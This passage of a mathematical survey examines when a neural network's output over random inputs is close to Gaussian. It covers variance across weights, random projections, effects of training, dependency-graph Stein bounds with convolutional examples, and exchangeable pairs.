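To find out how much networks differ, we need the variance of p(θ). For a fixed θ, p(θ)² is the probability that the outputs at two independently drawn inputs x and x′ both lie in E. Averaging over θ gives

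Var(p(θ)) = P(M(θ, x) ∈ E and M(θ, x′) ∈ E) − P(M(θ, x) ∈ E)².

The joint probability on the right depends on how one random network behaves at two inputs, so a theorem about one input does not determine it. If the outputs at two typical inputs are nearly independent over the random weights, the variance is close to zero and nearly all networks have about the same p(θ). If the two outputs are always equal, the variance is as large as it can be.

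Hoeffding used this idea in 1952 to study randomization tests. Dümbgen and Zerial give a general form of it in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011). For networks, the fixed-weight distribution approaches one distribution Q for nearly all weights exactly when the outputs at x and x′ approach two independent draws from Q.

The theorems for several inputs in the previous section provide the joint probability, because the region where both outputs exceed a threshold is convex. In the limit of infinite width, the two outputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance follows from the same kind of layer-by-layer calculation as the variance:

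K₁(x, x′) = β + ω x·x′/d, and then Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = β + ω E[φ(U)φ(U′)],

where U and U′ are Gaussians with the variances and covariance from layer l. This covariance generally does not vanish as the width grows. So a larger width brings each output closer to a Gaussian without making the networks more alike. There is also a technical gap: the constant in the theorem depends on the pair of inputs, and to average over pairs we would need a constant that works for nearly all of them.

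### A wide ReLU network

Take one hidden layer of ReLU units with ω = 2 and no biases, and let the entries of x be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/2. When the input dimension d is large, two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal and |x|² is close to d/2, so each pre-activation has variance close to 1 over the weights. The output variance is 2E[max(0, U)²] = 1, so the random-weight distribution at a typical input is approximately N(0, 1).

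For two nearly orthogonal inputs, U and U′ are nearly independent. ReLU values are never negative, so they have a positive mean, 1/√(2π), and the covariance of the outputs is approximately 2 · (1/√(2π))² = 1/π ≈ 0.32. The outputs at any fixed number of typical inputs therefore behave like m plus independent noise, where m is a random number with variance 1/π and the noise has variance 1 − 1/π. All inputs share the same m, so it is the network's mean over inputs. A typical fixed network has approximately the distribution N(m, 1 − 1/π) over inputs, and m differs from one network to the next.

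For a given network, m is easy to calculate. We replace each hidden unit's value with its mean over inputs and compute the output. Here, m is approximately (a₁ + … + aₙ)/√(2π).

The difference matters most for unlikely outputs. In the random-weight distribution, the probability that the output exceeds 4 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at every typical input. In the fixed-weight distribution, it is 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a network with m = 0 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for one whose m is two standard deviations above zero. The random-weight distribution therefore overestimates this probability by a factor of at least 50 for half of all networks. About 11% of networks exceed 4 more often than average, and they contribute most of the average probability.

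The joint distribution of the outputs at two inputs gives a tighter bound than the mean of p(θ) alone. The outputs at two typical inputs both exceed 4 with probability of about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the standard deviation of p(θ) is about nine times its mean. Markov's inequality applied to p(θ) shows that at most 0.32% of networks exceed 4 on at least 1% of inputs. Applying it to p(θ)² lowers that bound to 0.083%. The actual share in this limit is about 0.011%.

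Depth makes the networks differ more. With ω = 2 the output variance stays at 1, but the covariance between typical inputs grows with every ReLU layer:

| Hidden layers | Variance of m | P(output > 4), m = 0 | m one standard deviation above 0 | m two standard deviations above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
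| 10 | 0.87 | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

These values are for infinite width and input dimension, so we should not take the smallest ones as predictions for real networks. In every row, the average over all networks is still 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With ten hidden layers, 87% of the output variance is between networks, and each network's output varies little from one input to another.

The fixed-weight and random-weight distributions have the same Gaussian limit if φ is an odd function such as tanh and there are no biases. The covariance for orthogonal inputs is then zero, so m is close to zero for nearly every network. Random biases would make the limits differ, because all inputs share the same biases. The input dimension also has to be large for the limits to agree. In the earlier example with squared units and d = 10, no choice of hidden weights brought the skewness over inputs below 0.89.

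### Most directions are nearly Gaussian

The general theory behind this calculation concerns which one-dimensional projections of a random vector are nearly Gaussian. With the hidden weights fixed, let X be the vector of the n hidden units' values at a random input. The output a·X is then the projection of X in the direction of the output weights a.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman answered this in 1984 for most directions, under two conditions. The squared length |X|²/n must be nearly constant, and the overlap X·X′/n must be nearly zero, where X′ is an independent copy of X (here, the hidden values at another random input). The components of X may otherwise depend on each other in any way. Dümbgen and Zerial proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for most projections to approach one fixed Gaussian.

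The two-input argument explains both conditions. If the entries of a are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, then for given X and X′ the outputs a·X and a·X′ are exactly jointly Gaussian, with variances |X|²/n and |X′|²/n and covariance X·X′/n. If the lengths are constant and the overlap X·X′ is zero, the outputs are independent and have the same variance.

If the length varies from input to input, most projections are mixtures of Gaussians with different variances. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example that resembles a layer with sparse activity. Each component of X is independently √n with probability λ/n and 0 otherwise, so on average λ units are active. For λ = 1, about 37% of inputs activate no unit and give an output of zero, however wide the layer is.

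The ReLU layer fails the overlap condition, because its overlap is close to 1/π once we rescale its unit values so that |X|²/n is close to 1. *Random projections beyond zero overlap* (Wee and Tatikonda, 2023) covers this case. If |X|²/n is close to a constant ρ and the overlap is close to a constant q, then for most directions the projection is approximately N(√q·z, ρ − q), where z is a standard Gaussian that depends only on the direction. Setting ρ = 1 and q = 1/π gives the distribution found above.

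One could try to avoid the problem by subtracting each unit's mean, which makes the overlap zero, and then adding the output's mean back. Wee and Tatikonda warn that convergence of the full output does not follow automatically from the theorem for zero overlap, because the mean depends on the same random direction as the rest of the output, and convergence of two dependent quantities does not imply convergence of their sum.

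For a given layer, the mean square of the overlap X·X′/n is the sum of all the Cᵢⱼ² divided by n², where Cᵢⱼ = E[XᵢXⱼ] measures the correlation between units i and j. Reeves (2016), in *Conditional Central Limit Theorems for Gaussian Projections*, uses this quantity to bound the squared Wasserstein-2 distance to a Gaussian, averaged over directions. When the overlap and the fluctuations in length are both of order 1/√n, the bound is of order n^(−1/4), so by Markov's inequality most directions have a distance of at most order n^(−1/8). The constant is explicit but large. If X consists of n independent ±1 coin flips, the bound on the average squared distance falls below 1 only when n reaches about 2.6 million.

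Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, bounds the share of exceptional directions instead. The proof first shows that the distribution averaged over directions is nearly Gaussian, which requires only that the length be nearly constant. It then uses the fact that a smooth function on a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average at nearly every point. For this step Meckes needs a number B that limits the mean square of the projection in every direction. For a single test function, with values and slope of moderate size, the share of directions with error above ε is at most

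1.26 · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/(32B)).

With B = 1 and nearly constant lengths, 99% of directions have an error below 0.1 once the dimension reaches about 15,500. The bound for all such test functions at once is much weaker. For a distance of 0.5, it does not rule out every direction being exceptional until the dimension exceeds about 100 million, although Meckes does not claim that the result is sharp.

The theory extends to networks with several outputs. *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors* (Meckes, 2009) covers projections onto k directions at once, where k may grow like a small multiple of the square root of the logarithm of the dimension. According to Reeves, later work by Meckes puts the limit on k for the worst distributions at about 2 log n / log log n, where n is the dimension. Taken literally, this formula allows 8 outputs at a width of 10,000. With more outputs, each one could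 still be nearly Gaussian, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that they are jointly Gaussian.

Stronger conditions give much better rates. Klartag and Sodin found that if the components of X are independent with variance 1 and bounded fourth moments, the Kolmogorov distance is of order 1/n for a typical direction. The Berry-Esseen rate is 1/√n, which is the true rate for coin flips with equal weights. The equal-weight direction in the textbook theorem is therefore exceptional.

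Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2020), in *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums*, prove nearly the same rate for dependent components. They assume that the components have mean 0 and variance 1, are uncorrelated, and satisfy a Poincaré inequality,

λ · Var(u(X)) ≤ E|∇u(X)|² for every smooth function u.

The average Kolmogorov distance is then at most a constant times (log n)/(λn), and the share of directions whose error is at least r times this bound is at most 2exp(−√r). So for at least 99% of directions, the error is at most about 28 times the bound. *Rates in the central limit theorem for random projections of Martingales* (2024) studies similar rates for martingales, another class of dependent sequences.

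A Poincaré inequality is a demanding condition for real data. If the inputs form two well-separated clusters, a function u can be −1 on one cluster and +1 on the other, changing only in the gap. Its variance is close to 1, but its slope is zero at almost all of the data, so λ must be tiny. Hidden units are also usually correlated. A linear change of variables can remove the correlations, but uniformly random output weights generally do not correspond to uniformly random directions in the new variables.

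In the earlier table of skewnesses, equal output weights gave a skewness of 2.52 on a hidden layer where every pair of weight vectors had inner product 0.1, but this direction is exceptional. If we keep the hidden layer and choose the output weights uniformly at random, the skewness is typically only about 0.09 in absolute value, although the tails remain slightly heavy because the length of X still varies. The skewness is smaller because random weights mostly cancel the small component that all the units share, which equal weights add up.

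### Training can select exceptional directions

Projection pursuit is a statistical method that searches high-dimensional data for informative projections. Meckes gives the Diaconis-Freedman theorem as one reason to look for projections far from Gaussian. Most projections are nearly Gaussian whatever the structure of the data, so a Gaussian projection usually reveals little about that structure. Training also chooses weights for their usefulness on data, so it might find the same rare non-Gaussian directions.

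The chance of ending up with an exceptional network depends heavily on the search method. If someone draws k random networks and keeps the most useful one, the chance that it is exceptional is at most k times the share of exceptional networks. Meckes shows that when B stays bounded, the expected number of random trials needed to find a projection at a given distance from a Gaussian grows exponentially with the dimension. These bounds do not apply to gradient descent, which does not search by random trials.

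For example, suppose a classification problem has inputs x = 4su + g in 1,000 dimensions, where the label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, u is a fixed unit vector, and g is a standard Gaussian vector. A random unit vector w typically has an inner product with u of about ±0.03. The projections of the two classes onto w then have means of only about ±0.13 and variance 1, so the projection of x is very nearly Gaussian. Fewer than one direction in 10⁶³ has an inner product with u above 0.5 in absolute value.

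If we train a linear unit w·x to predict s with squared error, starting from w = 0, the first gradient step moves w in the direction of the average of sx over the training examples. With 1,000 examples, this average is 4u plus noise of length about 1, so its direction has an inner product of about 0.97 with u. Random search would practically never find this direction, and the projections of new inputs onto it have two separate peaks near −3.9 and +3.9.

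This calculation covers one linear unit on artificial data, and it does not establish how often trained networks behave this way. Some tasks have targets that are nearly Gaussian. But the calculation shows that "nearly all weights" in a theorem may not include the weights that training produces, even when the data satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Choosing weights using data can also make a sample estimate of the fixed-weight distribution less accurate. Dümbgen and Zerial compare the distribution of a projection over N sampled points with its population distribution. For a direction chosen independently of the sample, the average Kolmogorov distance between the two is at most of order 1/√N. For the worst direction in d dimensions, the corresponding bound is of order √(d/N).

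Suppose the inputs in the same problem are pure noise g and the labels are unrelated coin flips. After one gradient step on 1,000 examples, the projections of the training inputs have class means near ±1, while those of new inputs are exactly Gaussian with mean 0. The Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions is about 0.10, compared with less than 0.03 for a typical direction chosen without the data. We should therefore estimate a trained network's output distribution from inputs that were not used in training.

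### When the weights stay near their starting values

Training barely moves the weights of a very wide network in the linear regime from the previous section, where the training data are fixed, the learning rate is small and the width goes to infinity. One argument that a typical network should remain typical after training relies on this fact about the weights.

Each weight can be written as its initial standard deviation times a variable with initial variance 1. When gradient descent trains these variables on squared error, their total change by the end of training has squared length rᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ r, where r = y − f₀(X) is the vector of initial errors on the training inputs X. For a fixed data set with an invertible limiting kernel, this stays bounded as the width grows. The n variables for the output weights start with a squared length of about n, so their relative change is at most of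 order 1/√n.

But small changes in many weights can still change the output distribution. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 10,000, the output weights have a standard deviation of 0.014. Adding 0.00025 to each output weight, less than 2% of that standard deviation, raises m by 1. If m was 0 before, the probability of an output above 4 rises from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. To fit targets of ordinary size, training has to change the outputs by at least this much.

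The geometry of high-dimensional spheres also shows that keeping the weights close to a typical starting point does not by itself rule out an exceptional end point. Lévy's inequality, which Meckes uses to bound the exceptional share, implies that if a set contains one in a million directions in 10,000 dimensions, at least half of all directions on the unit sphere lie within distance 0.053 of it. For a fixed share, this distance shrinks like 1/√n, as does the movement of the weights during training.

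In the linear regime, training adds to the initial function a weighted sum of the kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ. If the number of examples is fixed and the inputs are high-dimensional, as in the ReLU example, a new input x is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs, and each Θ(x, xᵢ) is nearly constant. The correction then shifts the mean of the network's output but barely changes the shape of its distribution. If the number of examples grows with the input dimension, the small variations in the kernel can add up, as the class signal did in the classification problem.

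The averaging argument also works for trained networks if the new inputs are independent of the training run. A Gaussian approximation at each fixed input for networks trained from random initial weights bounds the average of p(θ) over those networks, and Markov's inequality applies as before. The Gaussian's mean is now the average trained output at that input, so the chance of exceeding a threshold can differ greatly from its value at initialization.

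This reply works only in the linear regime. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* lists three ways to study networks that do learn features: change the scale of the initial weights, let the training set grow with the width, or analyze networks of finite width. In each case, the trained function can depend on the data in ways that the linear approximation misses, and a bound for the random initial weights does not determine the distribution of the trained network's output over random inputs with its weights fixed.

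## Dependency graphs: Gaussian bounds for sums with few dependent terms

A Gaussian approximation bound for a fixed network must handle a sum whose terms are all functions of the same random input. The easiest case is when each term depends on only a few of the others. Stein's method then works almost as it does for independent terms, except that we remove each term together with the terms it depends on, instead of removing it alone.

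### Graphs and neighborhoods

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be random variables with mean 0. A graph with one vertex for each term is a dependency graph if any two disjoint sets of terms with no edge between them are independent. The neighborhood Nᵢ of term i consists of i and every term that shares an edge with it, and D is the size of the largest neighborhood. If the terms are independent, the graph needs no edges, so D = 1.

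A dependency graph may need edges even when every pair of variables is independent. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let X₃ = X₁X₂. Every pair is independent, but X₁ and X₂ together determine X₃, so the graph without edges is not a dependency graph. Janisch and Lehéricy (2022), in *Berry–Esseen-type estimates for random variables with a sparse dependency graph*, recall that for any m, there is a sequence of bounded, identically distributed variables whose sums do not satisfy the central limit theorem, even though every m of the variables are independent.

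If the terms are functions of independent inputs, joining every two terms that share an input gives a dependency graph. Adding edges to a dependency graph gives another dependency graph, so the complete graph, in which every pair has an edge, is a dependency graph for any sum, but it gives no information about which terms are independent.

### Removing a neighborhood from the sum

Let σ² be the variance of the sum and let W = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/σ. By Stein's equation, the Wasserstein-1 distance from W to a standard Gaussian is at most the largest value of |E[f′(W) − W f(W)]| over functions f with |f′| ≤ √(2/π) and |f″| ≤ 2. Ross bounds this quantity as follows.

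Write Yᵢ for the sum of the terms in Nᵢ, and let Wᵢ = W − Yᵢ/σ be what is left of W without them. Since Xᵢ has mean 0 and is independent of Wᵢ, E[Xᵢ f(Wᵢ)] is zero, and hence

E[W f(W)] = (1/σ) · Σ E[Xᵢ (f(W) − f(Wᵢ))].

W and Wᵢ differ by Yᵢ/σ, so f(W) − f(Wᵢ) equals f′(W)Yᵢ/σ with an error of at most Yᵢ²/σ². Substituting this shows that |E[f′(W) − W f(W)]| is at most R₁ + R₂, where

R₁ = σ⁻³ · Σ E[|Xᵢ| Yᵢ²] and R₂ = √(2/π) · E|1 − σ⁻² Σ XᵢYᵢ|.

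We bound R₁ by multiplying out Yᵢ², which gives at most D² products XᵢXⱼXₖ for each i. The mean absolute value of each product is at most the average of the third absolute moments of Xᵢ, Xⱼ and Xₖ. Summing over i gives R₁ ≤ D² · ΣE|Xᵢ|³/σ³.

For R₂, note that ΣXᵢYᵢ has mean exactly σ², because Xᵢ is uncorrelated with everything outside Nᵢ. So R₂ is at most √(2/π)/σ² times the standard deviation of ΣXᵢYᵢ. The variance of this sum is a sum of covariances between products XᵢXⱼ and XₖXₗ, which are zero unless the two pairs overlap or an edge links them. The number of nonzero covariances is therefore at most a constant times nD³, and Ross bounds the variance by 14D³ · ΣE[Xᵢ⁴]. (Ross's definition of a neighborhood requires only that Xᵢ be independent of the terms outside it. This step also needs unlinked pairs to be independent of each other, which a dependency graph guarantees.)

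Together, these give

Wasserstein distance ≤ (D²/σ³) · ΣE|Xᵢ|³ + √(28/π) · (D^(3/2)/σ²) · √(ΣE[Xᵢ⁴]).

The constant √(28/π) is about 2.99. If every term has variance 1 and σ² = n, the first part is at least D²/√n and the second at least 2.99D^(3/2)/√n. The bound is smaller when dependent terms are positively correlated, because σ² can then be as large as nD, and both parts are then of order √(D/n).

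That order is sometimes correct. If the terms form n/D independent blocks of D identical copies, the sum is D times a sum of n/D independent terms, and the Berry-Esseen rate is √(D/n). In other cases the bound is far from sharp. Ross applies it to the number of triangles in a random graph on N vertices, where each edge is present independently with probability N^(−α), and proves that the count becomes Gaussian for α < 2/9. Féray (2016) points out in *Weighted dependency graphs* that Ruciński had proved this for every α < 1.

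### Bounds in Kolmogorov distance

Louis Chen introduced the method in a 1971 thesis on Poisson approximation, according to Chatterjee's *A short survey of Stein's method* (2014). Pierre Baldi and Yosef Rinott brought it to wider attention in 1989. Cai, Shao and Zhang (2026), in *Refined Berry-Esseen bounds under local dependence*, credit them with the first explicit Kolmogorov bounds for dependency graphs.

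Kolmogorov distance again requires a bound on the probability that the sum lands in a short interval. With dependent terms, this bound must hold even when we know the values of the terms near Xᵢ. Chen and Shao (2004), in *Normal approximation under local dependence*, handle this by enlarging the neighborhood several times, so that Xᵢ is independent of everything outside a first set, that set is independent of everything outside a second, and the second of everything outside a third. If at most κ terms can interact with one of these enlarged sets, the Kolmogorov distance is at most

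75κ² · ΣE|Xᵢ|³/σ³.

For fixed κ, this bound has the same rate in n as the Berry-Esseen theorem. But in a general dependency graph κ can be as large as D⁵, which gives a factor of D¹⁰ in the bound.

Later work greatly reduced the dependence on D. Janisch and Lehéricy use Fourier analysis instead of Stein's method. If every |Xᵢ| is at most L, their bound is the larger of 68.5D² · ΣE|Xᵢ|³/σ³ and 22.88LD/σ. (Their own definition of D doesn't count the term itself, so their D is smaller by 1.) Cai and colleagues get the same powers of D as Ross and need only finite fourth moments, but they do not specify the constant, so their bound cannot be evaluated numerically.

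### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel of weights to every patch of an image. With a 3-by-3 kernel, the pre-activation at each position is a weighted sum of the nine pixels in the patch centered there. Suppose the weights are fixed, the pixels are random and independent, and the network applies φ to each pre-activation and averages the results over all positions.

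Two positions share a pixel if their rows and their columns each differ by at most 2. Each position therefore shares pixels with the positions in the 5-by-5 square centered on it, including itself, so D = 25. For a k-by-k kernel, D is (2k − 1)². D does not depend on the image size or the weights. It also does not depend on the number of kernels, because we can combine their outputs at each position into a single term.

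This gives a central limit theorem for a network with fixed weights. If the kernel stays the same while the image grows, the distance to a Gaussian is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of positions. The only other conditions are finite fourth moments and a variance σ² that grows in proportion to n. The kernel can be a trained one, as long as the random images are independent of the training.

The bound is much less useful at realistic sizes. A 224-by-224 image, a common input size for image classifiers, has n = 50,176 positions, so √n = 224. With D = 25, D²/√n is 625/224, or about 2.8. The Wasserstein distance between a standard Gaussian and any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most √2, because independent draws from the two have a root mean square difference of √2. The first part of the bound alone exceeds √2, so the bound gives no information at this size.

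The next table compares the three bounds that have explicit constants. It assumes σ² = n and terms equal to +1 or −1, which have the smallest possible moments for variance 1. It uses the grid version of Chen and Shao's bound, where κ is 441.

| Source | Distance | Bound for a 224-by-224 image | Pixels per side for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | Wasserstein-1 | 4.5 | 10,000 |
| Janisch and Lehéricy | Kolmogorov | 191 | 430,000 |
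| Chen and Shao | Kolmogorov | 65,000 | 150 million |

The value of σ² depends on the kernel, and this can change the bound considerably. For ReLU units and standard Gaussian pixels, ignoring the border of the image, Ross's bound gives:

| Kernel | σ² divided by its value for independent terms | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nine equal weights | 7.7 | 0.76 |
| Covariances between positions cancel | 1 | 9.4 |
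| 8 in the center, −1 elsewhere | 0.33 | 41 |

A blurring kernel makes neighboring terms rise and fall together, which raises σ², while an edge-detecting kernel makes them partly cancel. Even for the blurring kernel, the Wasserstein bound of 0.76 only guarantees a Kolmogorov distance of at most 0.78.

Chen and Shao discuss an extreme example of cancellation, due to Erickson. In a sequence of n terms, nearly all the terms cancel in neighboring pairs, so the sum reduces to only about √n independent terms. The true error falls like n^(−1/4), but their simple bound for such sequences grows like n^(1/4). Their more detailed theorem accounts for the cancellation and gives the correct rate.

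We can compare Ross's bound with the actual error when φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, the pixels are standard Gaussian, and the blurring kernel is scaled to length 1. The earlier skewness formula, √8 · tr(S³)/tr(S²)^(3/2), still applies, but S now contains the inner products between copies of the kernel at different positions. This makes tr(S²) about 4.46n and tr(S³) about 27.3n. The skewness is therefore 8.2/√n, or 0.037 for this image, which corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of about 0.006. Ross's bound is 2.4, about 400 times larger than this distance.

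Much of this gap comes from taking absolute values. The proof bounds all D² products in a neighborhood as if the three terms in each were perfectly correlated, although most positions in the neighborhood share only a few pixels. Ross notes that bounding R₁ and R₂ directly often gives better results.

If the kernel instead moves three pixels at a time, the patches do not overlap and D = 1. The sum then has only 74² = 5,476 terms, about a ninth as many, but they are independent. For ReLU units and standard Gaussian pixels, the Berry-Esseen theorem gives a Kolmogorov distance of at most 0.013. This guarantee is far stronger than the one for overlapping patches, although it applies to a different network.

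D grows quickly with depth. With L convolutional layers of 3-by-3 kernels, each final position depends on a square of input pixels with side 2L + 1, so D = (4L + 1)². For ten layers, D is 1,681 and D²/√n is about 12,600. With 56 layers, the position at the center of the image shares pixels with every other position.

### Sparse and dense layers

Suppose the inputs to a layer are independent, each unit takes at most k of them (its fan-in), and each input feeds at most m units (its fan-out). A unit can then depend only on units that share an input with it, so D ≤ km. With σ² = n, the bound can be below 1 only if n exceeds D⁴. For k = m = 4 and D = 16, this requires more than 65,000 units.

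Ordinary pruning, which deletes the less important connections of a trained network, does not make a layer sparse enough. If a layer has 1,000 independent inputs and 1,000 units, and a random 10% of the connections are kept, two units share about ten inputs on average, so nearly every pair has an edge in the dependency graph. If only 1% are kept, D is about 100 and D²/√n is about 316.

In a dense layer, every unit depends on every input, so joining units that share inputs gives the complete graph, with D = n. Ross's bound is then vacuous for all weights. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so the first part of the bound is at least 1 and the second at least 2.99. The total is therefore at least 3.99, although the distance is at most √2.

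The complete graph also doesn't show how strongly the units in a dense network depend on each other. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the weight vectors are orthogonal, the units are independent and the graph needs no edges. If we tilt the weight vectors slightly so that every inner product is 0.001, every pair of units needs an edge and D rises from 1 to n, although the output distribution barely changes at moderate widths.

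### Real images and text

The convolutional result assumed independent pixels, but in a photograph, neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface, and the lighting affects every pixel. In a document, the language and topic affect every word. If one variable influences all the inputs, all the terms generally depend on each other, so the only dependency graph is the complete one, however small the kernel is.

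Weak dependence of this kind can change the limiting distribution as well as the proof, as in the earlier network where every pair of terms had a correlation of 0.01. If a shared brightness level causes correlations of that size across 50,176 positions, the shared part accounts for 99.8% of the variance of the sum, and the shared part need not be Gaussian.

If the dependence weakens quickly with distance, the sum may still be nearly Gaussian. Proving this requires a method that measures how strongly two terms depend on each other, not just whether they do.

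### Weighted dependency graphs

Féray's method gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, with small weights for nearly independent terms. It measures dependence with joint cumulants. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance, and for three variables with mean 0 it is E[X₁X₂X₃]. For any number of variables, the joint cumulant is zero if they split into two independent groups.

For any list B of r terms, possibly with repeats, consider the trees of edges that connect all of them. The weight of a tree is the product of its edge weights, where an edge between two copies of the same term has weight 1. Let M(B) be the largest weight of such a tree. In the simplest version of the definition, the graph is a weighted dependency graph if

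|κ(B)| ≤ Cᵣ · M(B)

for every list B, where κ(B) is the joint cumulant and Cᵣ depends only on r.

The r-th cumulant of a sum is the sum of the joint cumulants over all ordered choices of r terms. Féray builds each tree one vertex at a time and shows that the total is at most a constant times nΔ^(r−1). Here Δ is 1 plus the largest total weight of the edges at any vertex, so it replaces D. After dividing the sum by σ, the bound on the r-th cumulant becomes a constant times nΔ^(r−1)/σʳ. If these values go to zero for all r from some order on, the sum converges to a Gaussian, by a theorem of Svante Janson. Féray's criterion is that

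(n/Δ)^(1/s) · Δ/σ → 0 for some whole number s ≥ 3,

which roughly means that Δ must grow more slowly than the standard deviation of the sum.

Féray applies this to random text in which each letter depends on the one before it (a Markov chain). Any two letters are generally dependent, but the weights fall exponentially with the distance between them, so Δ stays bounded. This gives a central limit theorem for the number of times a given word occurs. *Central limit theorems for patterns in multiset permutations and set partitions* (2018) uses the same approach for combinatorial patterns, where occurrences at separate positions are dependent but weakly correlated.

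The Ising model of magnetism, a grid of spins worth +1 or −1 that interact with their neighbors, is an example closer to images. Dousse and Féray (2016), in *Weighted dependency graphs and the Ising model*, derive central limit theorems for the number of times a pattern of spins occurs in a growing box. A small convolutional network can compute this count. If p is a pattern of k spins and x is a patch of the grid, the ReLU unit max(0, p·x − k + 1) equals 1 when the patch matches the pattern and 0 otherwise, so summing it over all positions gives the number of matches. The theorems therefore cover one kind of network with fixed weights and dependent inputs, although Dousse and Féray state them for spins.

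A dense layer can also have a useful weighted dependency graph. One example again uses φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, with standard Gaussian inputs, weight vectors wᵢ of length 1 and equal output weights. The joint cumulant of r units is 2^(r/2 − 1) times a sum over the (r − 1)! ways to arrange them in a circle, where each term is the product of the inner products between neighboring units' weight vectors. Leaving out one factor turns the circle into a path, which is a tree, so the definition holds with edge weights |wᵢ·wⱼ|.

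When every inner product is 0.1, both Δ and σ are close to 0.1n, so the criterion fails, correctly, because the layer's output does not become Gaussian. With random directions and as many inputs as units, Δ is about 0.8√n and σ is about 1.4√n. The criterion fails here too, even though the skewness falls like 5/√n and the output becomes Gaussian. This happens because the edge weights leave out the signs of the inner products, which make most of the contributions cancel. The criterion holds if the number of inputs grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n above 1, such as n^1.1.

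Féray's criterion also gives a Gaussian limit but no bound on the approximation error. Such a bound would require controlling how fast the constants in the cumulant bounds grow with r, which Féray describes as out of reach for weighted dependency graphs in general. Applying the criterion to a trained network would also require bounding the joint cumulants of its hidden units. Explicit formulas for the joint moments make this possible in Féray's examples, but no such formulas exist for real images or text.

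### Mixing conditions and trained networks

Mixing conditions are an older way to describe weak dependence in a sequence. Murray Rosenblatt's 1956 condition concerns an event A that depends only on the terms up to some time and an event B that depends only on terms at least k steps later. The largest possible value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| must go to zero as k grows. This suits time series in which the distant past has little influence on the present. The units of a dense layer have no natural order or distance, so it is not obvious how to apply the condition to them. In a sequence, the condition fails if a shared variable, such as the topic of a document, influences every term.

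*Central limit theorems for the outputs of fully convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves a central limit theorem for networks applied to time series. It studies weighted sums over time of f(Xₜ) − E[f(Xₜ)], where Xₜ is a time series driven by random shocks and f is a fixed Lipschitz function. The proof approximates the sum by martingale differences, which are terms whose mean is zero given the past. The argument does not require f to be untrained, so it could cover trained weights that are independent of the new series. But it relies on classical limit theorems that give no rate, so by itself it does not show how long the series must be for the sum to be close to Gaussian.

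*Probabilistic Numeric Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses a Gaussian approximation within a network whose input is uncertain. Each new feature is a weighted sum over the channels of the layer below, and the paper treats it as Gaussian as long as the channels are only weakly dependent. Weak dependence is an assumption about the trained network that the central limit theorem does not guarantee.

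No published work appears to use a dependency graph, weighted or not, to bound the distance between a trained network's output distribution and a Gaussian. Similar results may exist under other names, since statisticians often study the same sums without mentioning networks.

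## Exchangeable pairs and derivative bounds for functions of random inputs

In a dense layer every unit depends on every input, so looking for independent groups of units does not help. Another family of methods treats the output as a single function of random inputs, without splitting it into terms, and relies on how that function responds to small changes in the input.

### Exchangeable pairs

Two random variables W and W′ form an exchangeable pair if (W, W′) and (W′, W) have the same joint distribution. Suppose that W has variance 1 and that, for some a between 0 and 1,

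E[W′ − W | W] = −aW.

This is the linearity condition. On average, the change from W to W′ moves the value towards 0 by a fixed fraction a of its distance from 0. The condition also implies that W has mean 0.

Ross derives a Gaussian bound from this in a few lines. Let f be one of the functions in Stein's method and let F be its antiderivative. Since W and W′ have the same distribution, E[F(W′) − F(W)] is zero. A Taylor expansion around W turns this into

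0 = E[(W′ − W) f(W)] + ½E[(W′ − W)² f′(W)] + R,

where |R| is at most E|W′ − W|³/6 times the largest value of |f″|. By the linearity condition, the first expectation is −aE[W f(W)], and so

E[W f(W)] = E[f′(W) · (W′ − W)²/(2a)] + R/a.

The left side is therefore close to E[f′(W)] if (W′ − W)²/(2a) has an average close to 1 whatever the value of W. With the bounds on f′ and f″ for Wasserstein-1 distance, this gives

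Wasserstein distance ≤ √Var(E[(W′ − W)² | W]) / (√(2π) a) + E|W′ − W|³/(3a).

Ross explains the two terms by comparison with an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which describes a particle that a spring pulls towards 0 while noise of constant strength shakes it. The particle's long-run position is exactly Gaussian. The first term measures how much the strength of the shaking depends on the position, and the second grows with the size of the jumps.

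### Changing the input of a fixed network

For a network with fixed weights, we can get W′ by running the same network on a slightly different input x′. If x and x′ are exchangeable, so are the two outputs.

The simplest change is to pick one of the d input coordinates at random and draw it again. This gives an exchangeable pair for any independent inputs. If the output is a sum of functions of single coordinates, the linearity condition holds with a = 1/d. But hidden units mix the coordinates. For example, the output of the earlier quadratic network, with φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, weight vectors of length 1 and output weights 1/√n, contains squares xⱼ² and products xⱼxₖ. Redrawing one coordinate changes a given square with probability 1/d and a given product with probability 2/d, so the products decay twice as fast as the squares. With 1,000 random weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions, each part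 contributes about half the variance, and no single a fits at every input.

Gaussian inputs allow a better choice. Let y be a fresh standard Gaussian vector and rotate x slightly towards it:

x′ = cos(α) x + sin(α) y.

Each pre-activation zᵢ becomes cos(α) zᵢ + sin(α)(wᵢ·y), and averaging over y gives

E[zᵢ′² − 1 | x] = cos²(α) (zᵢ² − 1).

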